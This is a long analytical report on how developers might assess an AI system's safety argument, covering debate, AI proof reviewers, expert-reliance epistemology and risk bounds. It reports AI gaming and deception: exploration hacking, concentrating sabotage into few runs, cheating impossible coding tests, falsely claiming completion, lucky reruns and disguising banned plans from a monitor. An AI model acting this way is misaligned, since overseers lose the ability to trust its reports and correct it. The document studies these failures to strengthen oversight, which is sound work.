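1. Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can.
2. An agent that debates this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while people use the agent, because its training continues.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim fails if the agent deliberately avoids some strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For example, the agent might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it in training. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting exploration hacking but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

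The second claim depends on stable arguments and on human judges without systematic biases. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but a prover could learn to choose sub-claims that people consistently misjudge. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised this problem, and Irving agreed that it was a big issue. He noted that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, where people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

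A prover could also use one word in two senses. Heron might use one definition of "goal" to argue that goals settle early and another to argue that the tests would detect them. Each sub-claim could then be true even though the conclusion is false. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate does not yet include cross-examination.

The fourth claim is the most delicate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1 per cent of them are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes five bad actions. If the errors are independent, fewer than one run in 250 will contain five or more. But an agent could keep the same error rate by making five errors in every fifth run and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre to make such coordination harder, but they acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate anyway.

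The debate sketch states that nobody could make a strong safety argument this way with the techniques of 2025. The revised theorem of 2026 better supports the second claim but does not address exploration hacking. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for mostly justifying a finished system, whereas safety engineers use a case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it covers how developers train the system and requires checks to continue during use.

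### Experiments with less-informed judges

Researchers can test debate by giving the debaters information that the judge doesn't have. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people read a long passage and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. Judges saw only the arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. They picked the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from just one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

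Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Debate raised the accuracy of language-model judges from 48 to 76 per cent.

These are large improvements, but even the best figure means one wrong answer in eight. The models were also far weaker than today's, and the debates didn't go through many levels of sub-claims. Irving said in 2025 that most later experiments had been too small to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would prefer experiments that test whether well-trained judges who study each question closely nearly always get the right answer. A statistically significant improvement over a poor baseline can still leave judges too unreliable for a safety decision.

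A more basic worry is that debaters could settle many of these questions by quoting the passage. According to Buhl and colleagues, as of May 2025 the benefit of debate had not carried over to experiments where debaters had little or no more information than the judge. Reviewers of a new theory often face the same situation, because no hidden passage contains the answer.

Pfau has suggested a harder test, in which the debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and the judge, who can't see it, has to decide whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a correct proof that isn't the one in the book, so the judge would have to rely on arguments about which proof would be natural in a textbook, which is closer to the judgement that research requires.

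### How well AI reviewers catch false proofs

The newest large test of AI reviewers comes from the Ramanujan Challenge, a competition that a group at the Technion in Israel ran in July and August 2026. It set ten number theory problems. The organisers had unpublished proofs for eight, and the other two were open conjectures. They received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares AI reviewers with human experts on the 137 final submissions for the eight solved problems.

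They built a four-step procedure for the AI reviewers:

1. Programs run the Python code, build any Lean proofs and list missing steps or added axioms.
2. One AI agent summarises the written proof and its problems, while another does the same for the code. Neither sees the other's material.
3. Another agent compares the two summaries and lists any conflicts.
4. An agent uses all this to judge the written proof and the code separately as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

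Three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) each judged the submissions with and without this procedure. Sorani and colleagues capped the cost of each verdict so that the procedure wouldn't do better just by using more computation.

The procedure helped with code. Agreement with the experts rose from 54.2 to 63.3 per cent, and the share of verdicts that wrongly called code correct fell from 23.6 to 11.7 per cent. But the initial 54.2 per cent agreement was poor, because a reviewer that called every piece of code "partial" would have matched it.

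For written proofs, agreement fell from 66.2 to 63.3 per cent. The models became stricter, so they accepted fewer flawed proofs, but the share of correct proofs they marked down rose from 28.4 to 35.8 per cent.

For someone who mainly wants to avoid relying on a false proof, the reliability of an acceptance matters more than overall agreement. The published percentages imply that the models accepted about 12 per cent of the imperfect proofs without the procedure and 8 per cent with it. A correct proof was about six times as likely to be accepted as an imperfect one without the procedure, and about eight times as likely with it. The procedure therefore made an acceptance stronger evidence, even though the models agreed with the experts less often. An acceptance was still far from conclusive, because when a model called a written proof correct, the expert disagreed about one time in five without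 the procedure and one time in six with it.

The experts' verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Only one person judged each part of a submission, and the experts read AI-written summaries and used OpenAI's Codex while they worked. This AI help may have brought their verdicts closer to the models'. Stronger models may do better, though, since none of the three was its developer's strongest.

A quick search of Lean submissions for "sorry" or similar commands, which leave something unproved, was surprisingly informative about the written proofs that came with them. Experts judged only 11 per cent of the written proofs correct when the Lean submission contained such a command, compared with 49 per cent when it did not. A reviewer with hundreds of proofs to read could use this to decide where to start.

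Scientific papers are harder to review because most can't be checked with a tool like Lean. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Guijin Son and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found about a fifth of the errors, and only about 6 per cent of the errors it reported matched known ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to how today's would do. But they show why a reviewer should ask how many false alarms an AI system raises as well as how many errors it catches.

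### AI-generated defeaters

Safety engineers have tried similar help. In early trials on two systems, *CoDefeater* found that language models could suggest both defeaters that experts already knew and plausible new ones. These suggestions are useful to a team about to search for objections, since people can dismiss a bad one quickly and a good one may prevent a serious mistake.

The review of DeepMind's case suggests a more demanding test. An AI system could read a safety case before its outside review and list the defeaters it finds. The reviewers could then count how many of their own defeaters were on the list, and they should also record how long they spent dismissing the bad ones. A system that listed a dozen defeaters, including eight of the ten that DeepMind's reviewers added, would save them weeks, but one that listed the same eight among 500 might take up more of their time than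 it saved.

### When neither debater can check

Even a good debate may end with a question that experts can't agree on. For example, Bowkis and colleagues ask how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next model is scheming. Current methods assume that one person can answer each sub-question correctly. If that person gets this one wrong, it could invalidate any safety assessment that uses the experiment. Someone also has to combine the answers, which is difficult when their errors are correlated.

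They also give the best reply to this objection, which is that a sub-question doesn't have to be easy for decomposition to help, as long as people judge it more reliably than the original question. This seems right, and "is this experiment relevant?" is a better question to put to an expert than "is this model safe?" But nobody has established how often the sub-questions in alignment research are easier, and splitting a question can produce one that is smaller but just as hard.

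Suppose Heron debated another AI system about whether Osprey is safe. The second system might quickly expose a bad inference, such as the step from harmless goals to harmless behaviour. If Heron repaired that, the debate could move on to whether Osprey follows the same pattern as models ten thousand times smaller. An honest estimator might put the probability of that at 60 per cent. Heron could not show that this was too low, because neither system would have any data from a model of Osprey's size.

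The person who judges the last round would then have to guess. The proofs about debate assume that person's answer is correct, so if people tend to guess too optimistically, training would reward both systems for sharing that optimism. The debate could still help the developer find the right question in an afternoon, but the developer would have to train another model of Osprey's size to answer it.

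## Judging the system that produced the argument

If the developer cannot afford to train another model of Osprey's size, it has to decide how far to trust Heron. Judging the source of an argument is called process-focused evaluation, and people do it whenever they rely on an expert. Philosophers have worked out what makes such reliance reasonable, but some of their advice fails when the expert is an AI system.

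### Relying on someone who knows more

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having examined the evidence. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that such beliefs can be rational. If A has good reasons to believe a claim, and B has good reasons to believe that A does, then B has a good reason to believe the claim too, even if B can't understand A's reasons. Hardwig, who struggled with first-year calculus, gives his own belief in relativity as an example.

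He also argues that thinking for yourself is sometimes the less rational choice. Nobody has time to study everything they believe, and a person who tried would end up with crude, untested opinions. B can ask other experts about A, but this only lengthens the chain, which has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

That requirement applies to AI as well. If ten managers trust Heron's theory because a colleague recommended it, and the colleague had read only Heron's summary, they are all relying on Heron. The developer then has to find out whether Heron did the necessary work. Hardwig considers people experts if they have carried out a long and systematic inquiry, whether or not their conclusions are true. An outsider can often find out whether an inquiry took place. This is easier with an AI system than with a person, because the developer can log every experiment. But the logs of forty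 training runs don't show that Heron drew the right conclusions from them. Human experts usually improve their judgement as teachers and colleagues correct them over many years, whereas an AI system could run a thousand experiments in a week with nobody correcting it.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes judging the issue directly as extremely unpromising for the novice, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. Goldman looks for evidence about the experts instead. For example, if you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic, you have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the stranger is wearing a blindfold.

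He lists five kinds of evidence. The right-hand column is my assessment of how well each applies to an AI system.

| Evidence about a human expert | How well it applies to an AI system |
|---|---|
| How the expert argues and answers objections | Poorly, because a system can produce a fluent answer to any objection |
| How many other experts agree | Only if the others could have reached a different view |
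| What other experts think of this one, including credentials | Fairly well, if outsiders tested the same version on the same kind of task |
| Interests and biases | Well, if the developer discloses what training rewarded |
| Track record | Very well for checkable tasks, because people can set thousands of them |

Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate between experts without following the details. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. AI systems answer quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong, and they rarely run out of replies.

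It is better to look for statements that a novice can check. Goldman calls these exoteric, as opposed to esoteric statements, which only a specialist can assess. Heron's claim that early learning lays down lasting structure is esoteric, but its claim that the developer tested Osprey halfway through training is exoteric, because an engineer can look up the date. If several exoteric claims turn out to be wrong, the esoteric ones deserve less trust.

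Counting supporters can also mislead. A guru may have a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. Goldman calls such followers the guru's clones. Copies of an AI model are almost literally clones, so their agreement can mislead in the same way.

### Computational reliabilism

Scientists already rely on computer programs whose work they cannot follow. For example, no one could go through every step of a large climate simulation. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is a reliable process.

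They build on reliabilism, a theory that Goldman developed, which says that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. He compares this with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine is a sign that the next cup will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine is not. In the traditional theory, nobody has to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add a requirement that scientists give reasons for trusting the methods they use to establish reliability. They call the result computational reliabilism, and name four sources of evidence:

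1. Verification and validation. Scientists verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with observations.
2. Robustness analysis. They see whether models built in different ways give the same result.
3. A history of successes and failures with the techniques involved.
4. Expert knowledge of which assumptions are reasonable and what range of results to expect.

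Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself, but say climate scientists have to rely on it more because they have too little data for thorough validation.

Their example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of whole local populations connected by travel. The predicted timing of the peak was closely similar in both. The share of people infected was 5 to 10 per cent higher in the second, which the researchers traced to its simpler treatment of who meets whom. The agreement supports the predicted timing because the two models were so different. Having another team measure goals by a different method would be closer to this kind of test. Asking Heron the same question forty times would not be comparable.

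All four sources can provide evidence about an AI system, with two complications. Researchers eventually settle on a version of a simulation, but developers often replace AI models within months, so part of the track record keeps going out of date. A more serious problem is that an AI system may have learned from its training that some kinds of answer get checked and others don't, whereas a climate simulation runs the same way whether or not anyone can check its output. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a technique with a good history in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one.

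### What a clean track record proves

Suppose Heron completes n tasks, people check each answer independently, and they find no errors. If Heron's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can find the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent by solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate.

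The bound is about 10 per cent after 30 tasks without an error, 1 per cent after 300 and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A bound of 1 per cent means that a system with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a good record. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that Heron's error rate is below 1 per cent, since that would also depend on what people knew beforehand. A single error in 300 tasks raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and two errors raise it to about 2.1 per cent.

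There are several ways to make a record look better than it is:

- The tasks may not be independent. If the 300 tasks are really ten problems, each reworded thirty times, and Heron gets every version of a problem right or every version wrong, then n is 10 and the bound is 26 per cent.
- The checkers may miss errors. If they catch only half, 300 apparently clean tasks give a bound of 2 per cent.
- The developer may have chosen the best of many records. Among twenty systems with a 1 per cent error rate, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will get through 300 tasks without an error.

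A reviewer should therefore ask how the developer chose the tasks, who checked the answers and how many other versions it tested.

### Why the record doesn't cover uncheckable tasks

The 3/n rule assumes that the tested tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, but the sample never includes tasks that nobody can check. A system that is wrong on 0.5 per cent of all tasks would have the same track record as one that is wrong on 0.5 per cent of the checkable tasks and half of the uncheckable ones. Checking a million more tasks would not help to tell them apart.

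People need some reason to think that a system handles checkable and uncheckable tasks in the same way before they can extend its record from one to the other. No amount of sampling can provide that reason, so it has to come from knowledge of how the system works. *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post, makes a similar distinction between "black box" assessments of human experts, which use only their past accuracy, and "clear box" assessments, which look at what makes them accurate. Knowing what makes experts accurate helps estimate how far their expertise extends.

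For example, suppose Heron has an excellent record of predicting the results of training experiments. It could have the same record whether it works out how each change affects learning or remembers similar experiments. Its skill might extend to a new kind of model if it works out the effects, but probably won't extend very far if it relies on memory.

### Clymer's case for transfer

Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* (2025) gives a reason to expect good work on checkable tasks to carry over to tasks that can't be checked. Clymer is answering a worry he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two critics of plans to automate alignment research. The worry is that people want AI help with alignment because they don't know how to do the research, so AI systems trained on their judgements may simply learn their mistakes.

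Clymer proposes rewarding good habits of inquiry instead. Graders would score how an AI agent responds to evidence and whether it notices important uncertainties. They would set questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions like whether to legalise guns. The developer would train several agents in slightly different ways, then have them research and debate hard questions, such as whether to deploy a new model, for the equivalent of many months of human work.

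He then argues that this training would carry over to hard questions. He assumes that the agents' abilities extend to hard tasks, because otherwise the agents aren't yet catastrophically dangerous. The remaining question is whether they would report their findings accurately. If they mostly try to do their job, as people mostly do, their reports would be about as accurate as people's, and the developer would be no worse off than if people had done the research.

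Clymer doesn't think this would happen automatically. He finds it plausible that AI systems will tell people what they want to hear by default, and says his proposal fails if they learn to seek approval for its own sake. The proposal also requires them to stay honest as their research gets more complex. He suggests testing the method by withholding everything written after 2020 from the agents and seeing whether they forecast events better than people do and rediscover the main research results.

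That test is the best part of the proposal, because its answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. The argument for transfer is weaker. An agent could become dangerous through its skill at hacking, for example, while its judgement about alignment research stayed poor. The argument also assumes that the agents are not badly misaligned, which is the kind of thing people hoped the agents would help them find out. The developer would need a separate safety argument for Heron before it could use this argument to trust Heron's verdict on Osprey.

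In the comments, one critic objected that many kinds of agent are possible between earnest and scheming ones, such as agents whose goals change with their surroundings. Clymer replied that people are like this too, and that human institutions still tend to correct themselves over time. The critic answered that we have long experience of how people's goals change, but very little of how an AI system's goals might.

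Another commenter distinguished using AI to speed up research from deferring to its conclusions. An agent with no interesting ideas of its own could still save researchers a lot of time by running their experiments. It would need much better judgement before they could reasonably accept its conclusions without checking them.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to worry even about AI systems that are not scheming. A developer that trains a system on human approval corrects the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

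Suppose a system's reports contain 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 95 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, so they find 78 and miss 22. Training on their approval then removes 76 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now find about 6 of the remaining 24 errors and miss about 18. The number they find has fallen by more than 90 per cent but the number they miss by less than a fifth, so the system has improved much less than the reviewers would think. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued training could make the errors themselves harder to spot.

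AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent testing another model for scheming might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Models can sometimes identify the author of a text from subtle clues, so they might also recognize a test from clues that no reviewer would think to check.

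One possible remedy is to train the system on tasks with clear answers and hope that the skill transfers. For instance, a developer might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the system learns to predict the results of bad tests. Researchers also can't measure how well the skill transfers unless they can already judge the new designs. Bowkis and colleagues think researchers could either understand training well enough to predict what transfers or get better at judging the hard task itself.

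They also argue that AI systems' ability to write well is weak evidence of successful transfer to tasks that people judge badly. Nobody can specify exactly what good writing is, but people can easily recognise it and reward it directly.

This criticism applies to much of Clymer's proposal, since graders who try to reward careful reasoning may reward reasoning that only looks careful. The criticism applies much less to forecasts and rediscovered results, which can be checked against the facts. I think the disagreement is therefore mainly about questions that are never checked this way, and that Bowkis and colleagues have the better argument on those. Clymer's system might still do no worse than people, but that would not make its conclusions reliable enough to act on.

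### Cheating on impossible tasks

Developers have measured some of this behaviour directly. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from system cards, the reports developers publish about their models. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show which model is more honest. Both companies have since released newer models, whose rates may be higher or lower. But impossible tasks are a useful comparison for uncheckable questions, because an AI system may be unable to settle those either. In both cases, the honest response is to admit that it can't. A programmer can usually expose a false claim of success by running the code, but there is no equally simple test for a false claim to have settled whether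 a model is safe.

### When benchmarks do the grading

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a large experiment from an Anthropic fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in smaller models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. The experiment used benchmarks rather than human opinion to judge whether the research had succeeded.

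Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper and write the code. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own questions, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. The agent then trained the model, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agent could not change the paper after it saw the results. Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

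For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size. This is good evidence of transfer between checkable tasks, but the methods did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to work with instead of several.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea every time, but the comparison was unfair. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and luck inflated the score of the agents' best method because it was selected from about 150.

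The test for side effects was fairly weak too. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, and by about 10 to 12 points with five of them. All ten still passed, because the test had too few questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A reviewer who read only that the methods had "preserved" the models' abilities would get too favourable an impression.

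Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor that reviewed it. Some cases fall into more than one group. One lucky rerun reached the top three methods for the failure it targeted, but none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating.

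The 2.4 per cent includes only detected cheating. AI systems searched for it, and Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, confirmed each case. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a system more determined to get high scores might manipulate the tests.

They also tried something closer to Heron's task, by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve the behaviour of an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the Opus model's score on a set of automated behaviour audits to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little work. But Sonnet was trying to raise the score on those same audits, so the result is weaker evidence than a good score on hidden tests would be.

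### When the original authors do the grading

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on questions with no score to improve. They used the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ too much from what a model has learned to handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of access to AI models, and computing time for its experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

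They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. They also started with hypotheses that the authors found reasonable. But the agents abandoned these after small, unconvincing tests and never started over, although both had more than half of their budget for AI models left.

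In the second project, the agent tested six statistics from inside a model, found that none of them worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had made much the same objection.

The AI reviewer raised many of the problems that the experts later found, and it never accepted a draft. But it listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and its usual verdict of "weak reject" was more lenient than the experts'. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Another AI review tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave that tool's opinion too much weight. Because both papers were bad, we can't tell from this experiment whether the AI reviewer can recognise a good paper or rejects everything.

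Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to cheat. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. The agents usually gave up their more exciting claims when the data went against them. These agents would have passed a check for dishonesty alone, even though their conclusions were badly wrong.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some team members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, and they plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

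The most useful comparison is between this study and the one by Chen and colleagues, because Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents in both. It did well when it could measure its progress on benchmarks, but badly when it had to decide what would count as a good answer. The studies differ in other ways too, and writing a paper good enough for NeurIPS is harder than improving on an untrained model. Still, the model's success with benchmarks would have been a very poor basis for predicting its results in the other study.

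### A procedure for testing the producer

A reviewer should start by recording which system produced the argument, including its version, instructions and tools, and what kind of judgement the argument needs. For Heron, that is judgement about how training shapes a model's goals. A perfect record of fixing software bugs would give the developer very little evidence of that judgement.

The next step is to give Heron tasks whose answers are known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. One is research finished after Heron's training data ends, so Heron cannot have seen the results. The other is questions that specialists can answer but the usual reviewers can't, which also show whether those reviewers can tell a good answer from a bad one. Some tasks should contain a planted error, and some should be impossible to answer from the information given. The developer should mix all these tasks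 with ordinary work so that they are hard to recognise as tests.

Suppose Heron gets 60 such tasks, of which 30 have a clear answer, 15 contain a planted error and 15 are unanswerable. If it handles all 60 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for this mixture of tasks is about 5 per cent. But only 15 tasks tested whether it reports that a task is unanswerable, and the upper bound for those alone is about 18 per cent. The second bound matters more for Osprey, because the available data may not be enough to answer the question.

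People who check Heron's work should take similar tests. Reasoning Lab's *Experts and Expertise* quotes a journal editor's account of an experiment in which editors planted eight errors in a medical paper. A few reviewers commented on four or five, more found one or two, and quite a lot found none. If Heron's reviewers miss as many errors, their approval shouldn't count for much. The tests should also include some sound papers, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every bad paper.

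Heron should give a probability with each answer, and the developer should record it before anyone checks the answer. If Heron gives 100 independent answers a probability of 90 per cent each, about 90 should be right, though a count anywhere from 84 to 96 could easily be due to chance. If only 70 are right, the developer should treat 90 per cent from Heron as 70 per cent on that kind of task. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities may not help the developer decide which answers to check. For example, a system that is right 80 per cent of the time could give every answer 80 per cent. Kirgis and colleagues say that in their other tests, leading models were still poor at judging whether they had succeeded, even though they succeeded more often than before.

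The developer also needs to examine incentives, including its own. It should find out whether Heron's training rewarded answers that later proved correct or answers that people liked. Heron's instructions should allow it to report that it couldn't settle the question. Kirgis and colleagues required their agents to produce a paper, and think this may have pushed one agent towards claiming a negative result. Staff who want to use Osprey might keep asking Heron for an argument until they get a favourable one, so the developer should keep every attempt and show them all to the reviewer.

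Last, somebody has to compare what Heron reported with what it did. The logs may show experiments it ran several times and reported once, or steps it left out of its description. An AI monitor can search all the logs, but people should also read a random sample, because a monitor similar to Heron might overlook the same things. If they read 300 logs and find nothing wrong, they can bound the rate of concealment that a careful reader would notice at 1 per cent, but they can't bound the rate of concealment that such a reader would miss.

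A deliberate attempt to mislead a reviewer is much more serious than a wrong answer, which only raises the estimate of Heron's error rate. If Heron disguised a banned method, as some of the agents tried to do in the study by Chen and colleagues, its record might look good partly because people could check only some of its tasks. The developer should then stop relying on Heron's judgement about Osprey and keep only the parts of its argument that somebody else can confirm.

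## Setting a level of confidence and deciding what may rest on it

After all this checking, the developer still has not verified two conditions in Heron's argument and has only a rough idea of how often Heron is wrong. Waiting will not settle either condition soon enough. The developer can estimate roughly how likely each is to hold, compare the resulting risk with what it stands to gain and lose, and start using Osprey in a way it can reverse.

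### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that every risk estimate depends on the argument behind it. If experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance, that is the chance *if their argument is sound*. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound, and write P(X | A) for the probability of X if A is true. Then

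P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an AI system calculates that a plan has a one in a million chance of ending in disaster. A reviewer thinks the system's argument is 95 per cent likely to be sound, and that disaster has a 1 per cent chance if it isn't. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is 0.95 × 0.000001, or 0.00000095. The chance that the argument is unsound and disaster happens is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. Together they put the risk at about 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times the system's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If the system refined its calculation and got one in a billion, the reviewer's figure would hardly change.

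Physicists met this problem when critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of the physics behind that number. The chance of disaster could be tiny even if the physics was wrong, so this doubt doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. But it does mean that a reader learns very little from the difference between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰.

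Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in the argument can mean that the true risk is lower rather than higher. But when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The same reasoning lowers an estimate close to 100 per cent, so it should also reduce confidence in an AI system's claim that disaster is nearly certain.

### When the probabilities are guesses

The reviewer's 95 per cent and 1 per cent look like guesswork, but treating a risk as negligible is also a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are rarely available, but say that even crude ones change how people should read a very low estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but managers still had to decide whether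 to launch.

A reviewer who doesn't want to defend a single figure for the risk can give an upper bound instead. Let X be the harm and A be the event that the argument is sound. P(X | not A) can't be more than 1, so the risk can't be more than P(X | A) + P(not A). If P(X | A) is negligible, a reviewer who is 99.9 per cent sure that the argument is sound can put the risk at no more than about one in a thousand, without estimating how likely the harm is if the argument is unsound.

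Ranges are often more informative than single estimates. If the chance of a flaw is between 1 and 20 per cent, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the risk lies between one in 100,000 and one in 50. This range is very wide but may be enough if the decision would be the same at both ends.

The reviewer can also work out how much confidence the decision requires. Suppose an organisation will accept a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, and disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening if the argument fails. The argument then has to be about 99 per cent likely to be sound. "Are you 99 per cent sure?" is easier to answer than "how sure are you?" The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case thought exact probabilities would be too subjective, but they could have answered the first question.

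Past error rates help keep confidence levels realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on simple arithmetic. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. These figures don't measure how often AI-written arguments fail, but anyone who claims to be 99.9 per cent sure of a new argument that outsiders have not tested should explain why it is so much more reliable than ordinary research.

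It also helps to divide the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers need a theory of gravity, a model of where the asteroid and planets are, and correct arithmetic. If T, M and C mean that these three parts are good enough for the purpose, Ord and colleagues write

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

on the assumption that the arithmetic is equally likely to be correct whatever the theory and model. Suppose the three probabilities are 80, 75 and 99 per cent. The argument then has about a 59 per cent chance of being sound. Checking every calculation in Lean would raise that only to 60 per cent. An AI system that produces flawless calculations can therefore leave a reviewer almost as uncertain as before.

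The chance of a flaw never reaches zero, but a second argument can greatly reduce its effect. In the first example, suppose two independent arguments support the low figure, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is 0.25 per cent, so the risk falls from about one in 2,000 to about one in 40,000. Defenders of the collider had a second argument of this kind. The Earth and other bodies have survived billions of years of cosmic rays hitting them at higher energies.

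### Many results, one assumption

AI systems can produce ten favourable studies as easily as two, but the studies may not be independent. Bowkis and colleagues put no numbers on their example of ten papers that share an assumption, so the figures below are invented. Suppose a study is favourable 90 per cent of the time if a model is safe and 30 per cent if it is not. Each favourable study then triples the odds that the model is safe, and ten independent ones multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, its chance of being unsafe falls to about 0.002 per cent.

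Now suppose all ten studies use the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and if it is false, each study comes out favourably 90 per cent of the time whether or not the model is safe. A safe model produces ten favourable studies with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, in either case. An unsafe model produces them with probability

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰,

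or about 3.5 per cent. The ten studies therefore multiply the odds of safety by only about 10, and the model still has a 9 per cent chance of being unsafe. That is more than 5,000 times the earlier figure, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the studies.

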